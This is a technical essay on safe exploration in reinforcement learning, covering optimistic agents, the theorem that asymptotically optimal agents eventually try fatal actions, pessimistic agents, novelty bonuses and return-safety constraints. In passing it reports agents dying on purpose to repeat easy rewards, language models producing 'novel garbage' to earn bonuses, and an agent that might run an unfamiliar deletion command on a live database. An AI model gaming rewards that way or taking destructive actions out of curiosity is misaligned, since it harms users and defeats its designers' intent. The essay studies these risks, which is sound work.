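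The agent will also travel to reach untried actions. An untried action that is *k* unrewarded steps away is worth 100 × 0.99ᵏ, which exceeds 80 for any *k* up to 22. The agent would therefore stop working and walk up to 22 steps to try something new. An agent that chooses at random between stepping forward and going back to the start would complete a 22-step walk about once in four million attempts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists R-max among the common exploration methods that don't try to avoid danger, and adds that methods that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could do more harm than random actions.

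### Why optimism works when mistakes are reversible

When an optimistic agent tries an action, it either collects the reward it estimated or lowers its estimate. With *p* = 0.01, digging is worth about 39, so each dig earns the agent 41 less in discounted reward than working would. The agent needs only a limited number of digs to learn this, so its total loss is limited. An agent that never dug would avoid this loss, but it would earn too little forever in an environment where digging uncovered a treasure.

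Sealing the Pit raises the cost of a dig from 41 to 80. It also makes the lesson useless.

Even a small risk per trial adds up. Suppose an agent has 100 untried actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being fatal. The chance that it survives trying them all once is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 such actions, it is about 1 in 23,000. The chance is also about 37% if the agent must try each of 100 actions 100 times and each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fatal.

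If exactly one of the 100 actions is fatal, an agent that tries them all is certain to die. After 99 harmless trials, the last action must be the fatal one, yet R-max still assigns it a value of 100.

Some exploration is worth a risk of death. Suppose that digging is fatal with probability 1%, uncovers a treasure worth 1 per step forever with probability *q*, and otherwise leads back to Field. If one dig settles the matter, its value is

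$$0.99\,\big[\,100\,q + 80\,(0.99 - q)\,\big] \approx 78.4 + 19.8\,q .$$

This exceeds 80 only if *q* is above 8%. Without the fatal outcome, the threshold would be 4%. An agent that knew these odds would dig in some cases and not in others, but R-max acts as if *q* were 1.

### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that the danger extends beyond optimistic agents to every agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, however it explores. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than regret sublinear in *T*, because it is judged from the agent's current position.

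The theorem uses the following definitions, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- A **context** is a set of finite histories, such as all those in which the agent is now at Field. A computer must be able to check whether a history belongs to it.
- An **event** is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent enters the Pit at some point.
- An event is **accessible infinitely often** if some context keeps recurring and, each time it does, a fixed computable policy could bring about the event within *k* steps with probability of at least ε, for some fixed *k* and some fixed ε > 0. Otherwise the event **becomes inaccessible**.

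The theorem also needs an assumption called **No Heaven**. In the true environment μ, no course of action may approach maximum reward forever:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it does not do so on nearly every step.

The central lemma, "Try Everything", applies to any context that recurs forever, any computable policy and any number of steps *m*. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows that policy for *m* steps from that context infinitely often.

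To see why, suppose that the agent tries some action in a recurring context only *n* − 1 times, and that a second environment is identical to the true one until the *n*th try, after which every reward is 1. The agent never makes the *n*th try, so it observes the same things in both environments. In the second environment, that try would be worth 1 every time the context recurs, while the agent's value stays clearly below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, so the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the premise. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans by induction on *m*.

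The imagined environment resembles R-max's artificial state, which also gives the maximum reward forever. An R-max agent stops expecting an action to lead to such rewards once it has tried the action often enough, but a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can never rule them out. If an action is fatal once in a million tries, an agent that stops after 1,000 tries has a 99.9% chance of surviving, while one that never stops is certain to die eventually.

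The theorem holds because, if an event stays accessible, the agent keeps following the policy that could cause it. After *n* separate attempts, the probability that the event has not happened is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The assumption holds in the sealed-Pit example because the highest scaled value is 0.8. An agent outside the Pit is never more than two steps from it, so falling in remains accessible until it happens. Every strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore falls into the Pit with probability 1.

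Cohen and colleagues proved a similar theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it covers only contexts that take up a positive share of all steps in the long run. The example meets this condition, because an agent that never fell would spend every step outside the Pit. If opportunities for disaster became ever rarer, arising only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the theorem would not imply that the agent takes one of them.

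### Destroyed or incapacitated?

Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed", and call the agent incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. In a footnote, they defend the word "incapacitated" by arguing that, although a chess program that cannot destroy itself has lost nothing, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before its destruction became inaccessible. They compare this with mental hospitals, where staff know that a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

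Such a loss is not mathematically necessary. Suppose an agent keeps improving its protection, so that its successive dangerous attempts destroy it with probabilities 1/2², 1/3², 1/4² and so on. It then survives infinitely many such attempts with probability 1/2. Its destruction has become "inaccessible" in the formal sense, because the risk per attempt eventually falls below any fixed ε, but the agent can do as much as before. "Destroyed, incapacitated or ever better protected" would be more accurate. The third possibility is demanding, however, because a fixed risk at every attempt, however small, eventually leads to destruction.

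The theorem also gives no time by which the agent must face the danger. Suppose that an agent explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, and that each exploration is fatal with probability 1%. On average, it explores only about 14 times in the first million steps, and it has about an 87% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival tends to zero, but takes about 10³⁰ steps to fall to one half. This schedule explores too rarely to be optimal in every computable environment, so the agents in the theorem may face the danger sooner, by an amount that depends on the agent and the environment.

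The theorem shows that an agent cannot guarantee eventual optimality in every computable environment if it forever refuses to test anything that might kill it. One author, for example, wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make flight possible. The child never tested the idea, and so may have missed a lifetime of flying.

### Exploration without optimism

The theorem covers three well-known agents for general environments, none of which assumes that untried actions are rewarding:

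- The Thompson sampling agent explores by posterior sampling. If the environment it draws wrongly promises a better policy, the agent discovers this by testing the policy.
- BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time.
- Inq, the strongly optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues built earlier, considers "expeditions" of every length, which are plans chosen for the information they should yield.

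Information-seeking agents take an untried action because they cannot predict its result, whether or not they expect reward from it. This applies to fatal actions too. According to Cohen and colleagues, all three agents try everything even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

Cohen and colleagues tested these agents in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 per step forever. The agents initially assigned equal probability to a cell being empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap, but they still explored until they fell into a trap. A fourth agent, which left exploration to a mentor that avoided traps, received more reward than the other three.

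An agent that only maximises expected reward under its beliefs can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, action A always gives a reward of 1/2. Action B either never gives a reward, with a prior probability of 1/2, or gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always choosing A. If the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent chooses A forever. Even if B starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop, given what the alternative leads to.

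### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about safety

An agent can be optimistic in one estimate and cautious in another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) studies repeated episodes that begin in a fixed state and end when the agent reaches a goal. In each episode, the probability of entering an unsafe state before the goal must not exceed a limit, here called *u*.

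Before each episode, the first algorithm lowers the estimated cost of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. It also raises the estimated probability that these actions lead to an unsafe state, by three times the margin of error. If no policy passes this stricter safety test, the agent uses a safe baseline policy. With high probability, every policy it uses satisfies the true safety limit, and its regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

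Before the algorithm runs, the designer must supply a safe action for every state close to an unsafe one, or for every state if it is unclear which ones are close. The designer must also know an upper limit on episode length. With *u* = 0.01 and at most 100 steps per episode, each safe action must lead to an unsafe state with probability at most 0.0001.

The limit also applies per episode. Mazumdar and colleagues assume that the agent can leave unsafe states, so it can learn from a bad episode and do better in the next. If the unsafe states were fatal, an agent with a 1% risk of entering one in each episode would again have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 episodes.

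Some methods for learning under safety constraints apply optimism to safety as well as reward. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to correct overly conservative exploration. It shifts the agent towards actions whose upper estimate of reward is high and whose lower estimate of safety cost is low. This may speed up learning if violations are temporary. But if an untried action could be fatal, optimism about its safety cost repeats R-max's error.

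### Pessimism as the opposite principle

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reverse optimism altogether. Their agent starts with a prior over possible models of the world and updates it with experience. At each step, it collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. If $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_{t}$ is this set, the agent follows the policy

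$$\pi^{\beta}_{t} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_{t}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}),$$

which has the best worst case. The design comes from an earlier optimistic agent that had a maximum in place of the minimum.

Suppose an agent at Field gives 90% probability to a model in which digging uncovers a treasure and 10% to one in which it leads to the sealed Pit. Digging is worth 99 in the first model and 0 in the second, or 89.1 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward digs. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 considers both models and keeps working, because the worst case for digging is 0. With β = 0.8, it considers only the first model and digs.

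Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has not happened yet and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where *w*(μ) is the prior probability of the true environment. The proof imagines a second environment that is identical to the true one until *E* happens, after which every reward is 0 forever. The constant *c*_E is the prior probability of this environment divided by *w*(μ). As long as *E* has not happened, both environments fit the data equally well. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always includes the bad one, and causing *E* has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses something else, or lets a mentor choose if every option has a worst case of 0.

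The argument has the same structure as the "Try Everything" lemma, with an imagined hell in place of an imagined heaven. Neither argument depends on what the untried action actually does, so the optimal-in-the-limit agent tests fatal actions as well as harmless ones, and the pessimistic agent avoids even first-time events that would have been beneficial.

Strong protection requires extreme pessimism. If *w*(μ) is one in a million and *c*_E is 0.01, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent assigns the true environment a much higher probability before taking over. They also assume the true environment is among the agent's models and acknowledge that the agent requires too much computation unless the set of models is very simple.

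In a forum post with the same title, Cohen adds that it is unclear how useful the agent would be with a β high enough for us to trust it (michaelcohen, 2020). The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah comments that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. He doubts that a method that ignores what people value can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other methods.

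### What pessimism costs

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the drawback in a small experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Each agent chose repeatedly between two options, one with a 70% chance of a reward of 1 and the other with a 30% chance. In "risky" worlds, the better-looking option sometimes gave −1,000. One agent judged each option by its worst case across safe and risky worlds, while the others assigned a probability to the world being risky.

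| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The reported regrets imply runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent chooses the trapped option. An agent that keeps choosing it until the first catastrophe should therefore have a catastrophe in about 63% of runs, close to the observed 65%. Thompson sampling with the same wrong prior did hardly better, at 64.5%. The worst-case agent had the advantage of not needing accurate beliefs, but it performed no better than an agent that had them, and in mostly safe worlds it had about a hundred times the median regret.

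A pessimistic agent can also get stuck without any physical trap. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes an agent that chooses a safe action because the alternative has a bad worst case. The safe action provides no information about the alternative, so the agent's beliefs never change, it makes the same choice forever, and its regret grows linearly. If digging at Field uncovers a treasure, an agent that always works loses 200,000 over a million steps, a quarter of what an agent loses by falling into the sealed Pit at the start.

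The paper argues that the right balance between robustness and exploration changes as the agent learns, so a fixed level of pessimism is a mistake. But becoming less pessimistic over time makes an agent safer only if it has learned something relevant, and an agent that works at Field for a million steps learns nothing about digging.

### Recognising danger before trying it

An agent could avoid this dilemma if it could tell which untried actions are dangerous without trying them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Very little prior knowledge is needed to tell which is safer. R-max has no such knowledge, because it gives every untried action the same estimate and learns about each state-action pair separately.

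Moldovan and Abbeel therefore consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about an action before taking it. To do this, the agent needs beliefs that link different states. Suppose that Field has holes of different depths, and that an agent needs about 10 attempts to climb out of a one-metre hole, 100 from two metres and 1,000 from three. An agent that relates depth to escape time would predict a million attempts from six metres. It could then use mistakes it has recovered from to avoid the deepest holes. This fails if the fatal holes look just like the harmless ones, since every safe trial then makes the agent more confident about the next.

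An agent's own experience is also a biased sample, since it never contains an action that ended the run. Examples of fatal mistakes have to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator or a designer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that designers often program specific precautions, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all, but is unlikely to be enough for an agent that runs a power grid.

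An agent's prior beliefs can also be too pessimistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses "dogmatic beliefs" about catastrophe, which an agent never corrects because they keep it from trying the actions that would disprove them. The value of the information it might gain is often too small to overcome such beliefs. The paper calls finding safe exploration strategies that do overcome them a critical open challenge.

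## Do novelty bonuses in deep reinforcement learning carry the same risk?

R-max and UCRL2 keep a record for every state-action pair, which does not work when a state is a video frame, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same frame twice. In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate values or choose actions, designers instead add an exploration bonus for observations that are new to the agent. These bonuses can also draw an agent towards danger, though less directly than R-max's optimism does, and how strongly depends on what happens after the agent dies.

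### From visit counts to prediction errors

An early algorithm with an explicit bonus is MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), from Strehl and Littman. The agent plans with its average observed reward *r̂* and the observed transition frequencies *p̂*, and adds a bonus that shrinks with the number of tries *N*(*s*, *a*):

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a) \max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SAm/\delta)}{2}} .$$

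Here *m* is the number of tries after which the agent stops updating its estimates for a state-action pair. The bonus is large enough to cover the sampling error, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the agent never underestimates an action's value. Strehl and Littman used this to prove a PAC-MDP bound of the same order as R-max's, and it too holds in every finite MDP. In the Home, Field and Pit example, with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and *m* = 300 million, β is about 356. The bonus for digging falls to 1 after about 127,000 digs.

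Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this idea to images. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each image. Let ρ be the probability of image *x* before the model learns from one more sighting of it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The **pseudo-count** is the number of earlier visits that would explain the change:

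$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}, \qquad \text{bonus} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N(x) + 0.01}} .$$

If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0012, the pseudo-count is about 5 and the bonus about 0.022. A completely new image earns 0.5.

A different approach rewards the agent for failing to predict what happens next. In Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, one network condenses each image into features φ, and another predicts the features of the next image from the current ones and the action. The curiosity reward is the prediction error,

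$$r^{\text{cur}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\| \hat\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_{t+1}) \right\|^2 ,$$

where η sets its scale. Pathak and colleagues train the features to reveal which action the agent took, so that they leave out details it cannot influence, such as leaves moving in the wind.

Prediction error has a known weakness, the "noisy TV" problem. A screen showing random static remains unpredictable however long the agent watches, so it keeps earning reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid this by having the agent predict something that isn't random. In random network distillation (RND), a target network *f* with fixed random weights converts each observation *x* into a list of numbers, and a second network *f̂* learns to reproduce them. The bonus is

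$$\left\| \hat f(x) - f(x) \right\|^2 ,$$

which tends to be large when the agent has seen few similar observations.

### What remains of the optimism guarantee

If the density model records only how often each state has occurred, pseudo-counts equal true counts, and the theory of count-based bonuses still applies. Bellemare and colleagues expected similar guarantees for images but did not prove any. In the game Freeway, their pseudo-counts grew with the real number of visits but were much smaller, and the ratio between the two varied from place to place. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time and never to assign an image a lower probability after training on it.

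Bonuses for information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs, can be too small to give a PAC-MDP guarantee. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus limited to a multiple of 1/*N* is enough, because sampling error shrinks only as 1/√*N*. They show that the information gain from a single observation is at most 1/*N̂*.

The bonuses of Pathak and colleagues and of Burda and colleagues have not been proven to keep the agent's estimates above the true values. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), RND depends on a suitable choice of random weights, and its bonus fades as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent, but its analysis treats the target outputs for different states as independent, which is doubtful when states look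 alike.

In R-max and MBIE-EB, an action is attractive before the agent has ever tried it. A deep agent instead receives its bonus only after reaching a new observation, and its network estimates the value of untried actions from similar experience. It may therefore first dig by accident, or because digging resembles an action that once led to a new observation.

What happens next depends on restarts. Suppose that falling into the Pit sends the agent back to Home, and that each sight of the Pit earns a bonus of 16/√*N*. Each fall reduces the agent's reward by 1.6 (0.8 for the dig and 0.8 for the walk back to Field), so the agent keeps digging until it has fallen about 100 times. If the Pit is sealed and there are no restarts, the agent falls only once, so the bonus for seeing the Pit can't encourage a second dig. But bonuses for other rarely visited places can still lead an agent to the edge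 of a trap.

### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Most early results come from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps and very few rewards. Most agents before 2016 scored close to zero. With pseudo-counts, the agent of Bellemare and colleagues learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. Two years later, Burda and colleagues reported the following average scores:

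| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 |
| Agent trained with PPO, without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Best earlier method in their comparison | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with RND | 8,152 |

The best RND run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. The agent that predicted the next observation got stuck on a version of the noisy TV. It moved back and forth between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could not predict whether it would cross from one room into the other.

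These agents could die any number of times. Most of the RND experiments used 1.97 billion frames from 128 copies of the game running in parallel.

### Why a curious agent may avoid dying

A novelty bonus can make an agent more careful. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with curiosity as their only reward. They removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so that "death is just another transition to the agent". The agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as play continues, but losing all lives restores the familiar wall.

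Pathak and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in Super Mario Bros., where their agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so. They suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being interesting. Neither paper reports how often the agents died, so the evidence is limited to the researchers' observations and their explanation of them.

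The explanation depends on where the agent restarts. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 per step at the edge of known territory and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Staying at the edge has a value of 100. If death sends the agent back 100 steps, the value drops to about 37, a loss of about 63. If death sends it back only ten steps, the loss is about 10, so an agent that expected a bonus of 20 from an unusual death scene would choose to die. If death were permanent, the loss would be 100 in both cases.

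Training code can reproduce this full loss by ending the sum of future bonuses at "game over". Burda and colleagues chose not to do this in the RND paper, arguing that it could make an agent too cautious to attempt a difficult jump towards a secret room, when failing only means having to replay the game. Their agents found more rooms when the sum continued across restarts. Burda and colleagues do end the sum of the game's score at "game over", because otherwise an agent might collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

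Even the full penalty for death would not protect an agent from its first fatal mistake, because it learns of that penalty by dying. Mario's first level also contains a pit 38% of the way through, and crossing it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Pathak and colleagues' agent kept falling in and never discovered that the level continued on the other side.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues also report that once their RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing near dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!.

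Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, but did not test this explanation. It fits their plot of the bonus during one episode, where four of the labelled peaks coincide with losing a life and eight with a narrow escape. Danger may also keep a state rare by shortening each visit. An agent can spend thousands of frames in a safe room, but a visit to the skull soon ends in escape or death, leaving the predictor few frames to learn from.

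The agent can therefore be good at avoiding death and still seek out danger. Restarts limit the consequences, but without them even a small risk per jump would add up. *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity* (2020) warns that learning from curiosity alone could be catastrophic in autonomous driving or in robots that work with people, where unexpected movements can do harm.

### Counting the deaths

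Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, measured this harm in a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and lava. Falling into lava ended the episode. They ran each agent five times, for 10,000 steps each time. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but often risked death. It kept trying to predict its partly random movements on the ice and slipped into the lava.

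Another agent sought **empowerment**, which measures how much its choice of action determines the next state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega} \; I(S'; A \mid s),$$

where ω is a probability distribution over actions and *I* is the mutual information between the action and the next state. In the example with the sealed Pit, empowerment is about 1.58 bits at Field, where three actions lead to three different states. It is 1 bit at Home and 0 in the Pit. An agent that knew these values would stay out of the Pit without any reward for safety.

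In the experiment, the empowerment agent never died, but it never left its starting state. In its model, untried actions were equally likely to lead anywhere, so unexplored places seemed to offer no control. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than one rewarded only for information gain. The advantage was smaller for agents that learned a representation of the world from images.

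Discoveries per death is a useful measure only if the agent can continue after dying. Standard measures of safety in training have the same limitation. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) discusses the average safety cost over all of training and proposes adding the expected longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. If the environment restarts after a fatal step, both measures can count the death as a single unsafe step, the same as a brief, harmless violation.

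Some methods combine an exploration bonus with a safety limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), the agent first expands the region it has established as safe, then uses an optimistic bonus to seek reward inside it. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) loosens the safety limit early in training and tightens it later. This helped simulated robots learn, but it permits the most violations early on, when the agent has learned the least.

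*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) restricts possibly unsafe exploration to a simulation that the agent has learned from data. In the real environment, the agent tracks the safety cost of each episode and has a safe policy to fall back on, so that with high probability no episode exceeds the limit. The guarantee relies on cost estimates that are pessimistic enough to cover actions the agent has not tried.

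### Bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar bonuses to language models, mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. There, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reviews many of these bonuses, including rewards for uncertainty in the model's choice of words, for rarely seen answers and for answers with an unusual meaning.

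Several of them adapt the methods described above. *Count Counts* (2025) trains a network to estimate visit counts during reasoning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that plain counts do not suit such large spaces and that RND needs cumbersome extra networks, so it uses a bonus based on the model's internal activations. This type of bonus has strong guarantees in simple linear problems, but they do not automatically extend to a language model. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model itself assigns low probability, and caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward so that novelty does not come at the expense of quality.

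A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no damage to the environment, since the next attempt starts again from the same question, but training can damage the model itself. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added an RND novelty bonus to the training of small language models. They had to restrict it to correct answers, because otherwise a model could earn reward by producing "novel garbage". With this restriction, the bonus made answers more varied, but it still slightly reduced mathematical performance and lowered scores on tests of general knowledge. Such losses are hard to repair by further training, because the reward depends only on mathematics and does not fall when the model loses other knowledge.

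Punjwani and Goldblum use two models. An "explorer" trains with the bonus, and a separate "student" learns from at most 500 of the explorer's correct solutions per round, then continues training without a bonus. The student outperformed a model that had trained without a bonus for four times as many steps, and it avoided the loss of general knowledge. Exploration may still damage the explorer, but this does not matter because the explorer is never deployed and they can return to a saved copy of the original model.

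Language models that act as agents can change files, accounts and other systems, so their mistakes may last longer. At present they often investigate too little. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), agents came across unexpected things in their environment in more than 87.9% of runs in every configuration, but often did not look into them. Giving one model an editing tool made it follow up its discoveries 13.7% to 48.3% less often, in relative terms.

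*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that many "curiosity" bonuses for language models, including the one in *CDE*, measure how novel the model's own output is, not how the environment responds. Such a bonus gives an agent little reason to test an unfamiliar command to see what it does. The paper would reserve the word "curious" for agents that predict the effects of their actions, learn from the results, choose actions for what they expect to learn, and retain that knowledge.

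None of these requirements limits which actions an agent may try. An agent that met them would have a reason to run an unfamiliar deletion command on a live database, because it could not yet predict the result. The agent could learn almost as much by running the command on a copy, which it could then discard.

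## Can exploration be limited to places the agent can return from?

If there is no copy to experiment on, an agent can still check before each move whether it could get back. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to how novice pilots fly model helicopters: they lift off slightly, land again, and stay low enough that the helicopter would still come down safely if switched off. Their paper turns this habit into a constraint that works with any exploration method based on bonuses, including R-max.

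### The chance of getting home

The agent starts in a home state *s*₀ with a belief β, which assigns probabilities to the different transition probabilities *P* that the environment might have. It explores with an outbound policy π_o until a random time *T*, when someone recalls it, and then switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is **δ-safe** if

$$\text{there is a } \pi_r \text{ such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}] \,\right] \ge \delta ,$$

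where *S*_T is the agent's state at the recall, and *B* equals 1 if the agent ever reaches home and 0 otherwise. The innermost expectation is the chance of getting home from *S*_T. The other two average this chance over the places where the recall may find the agent and over the environments it considers possible. Here δ is the required probability of success, so a higher δ is safer. In the earlier guarantees, δ was the permitted probability of failure.

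Suppose an agent at Home believes there is a 10% chance that the Pit is sealed, and plans to walk to Field, dig and climb out. If the recall comes with probability 0.01 at each step, it has a 98% chance of coming after the dig. The chance of return is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.98, or about 90.2%, so the plan is acceptable for δ = 0.90 but not for δ = 0.95. The formula has no deadline, so an exit that takes a million attempts counts as a guaranteed return. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires the agent to return within a fixed number of steps.

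They also give counter-examples to three simpler definitions, restated here with the Pit. The simplest is a list of forbidden states and actions. Suppose each dig has a 1% chance of dropping the agent into the sealed Pit and otherwise leaves it at Field. An agent that digs twice and stops has a 98% chance of getting home, but one that digs forever is certain to fall in. Both policies use the same action, so we can call the policies safe or unsafe, but not the action.

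The formula requires a single return policy for all the environments the agent considers possible, because a way back can exist in each of them without the agent knowing which way it is. Suppose the Pit has two tunnels, one leading Home and the other to a shaft with no exit. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that can't tell the tunnels apart has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Planning the return with average transition probabilities can make the agent overestimate its chance of getting back. Suppose climbing out either always works or never works, with equal probability. An agent that used the average would treat each attempt as succeeding independently with probability one half, so it would expect to get out after about two attempts. Its chance of ever getting out is only 50%, because if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

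### A constraint that a computer can check

The exact constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles it efficiently in all cases. The proof encodes 3SAT as an MDP. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. In the MDP, the agent goes from its home *D* to a state *S* and waits there until it is recalled. On the way back it must pass through one of three states for each clause, so 50 clauses give 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible routes. It can leave a state only if the matching term is true. If the agent considers every assignment equally likely, it has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Strictly speaking, this shows that checking a given policy is hard, not that finding a safe one is, since an agent that never leaves *D* is safe.

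Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the chance of return with a lower bound that is easy to compute. The agent plans with the average transition probabilities *P̄*, but pays a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\min\big(0,\; P(s'\mid s,a) - \bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty is the average amount by which the true probabilities fall short of *P̄*. This is enough because no next state can be worth more than 1, a certain return. The calculation then has two steps:

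1. Find the return policy with the highest penalised chance *v*(*s*) of getting home from each state. This is an ordinary planning problem.
2. Find the outbound policy with the highest reward and exploration bonus, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\Big((1-\gamma)\,v(S_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(S_t,A_t)\Big)\right] \ge \delta .$$

Linear programming solves the second problem efficiently. Every policy that satisfies its safety constraint is δ-safe, but the constraint also excludes some δ-safe policies. If climbing out of the pit either always works or never works, the penalty is −0.5 per attempt and *v*(Pit) is 0, although the true chance of return is 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty in their grid experiments was twice as large as necessary. Halving it in this example would raise *v*(Pit) to the true value of 0.5.

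### Exploring more by risking less

They tested the method on a simulated rover in a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of up to only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters it could not leave. It had rough height data from a satellite and could measure nearby heights more accurately. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

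| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

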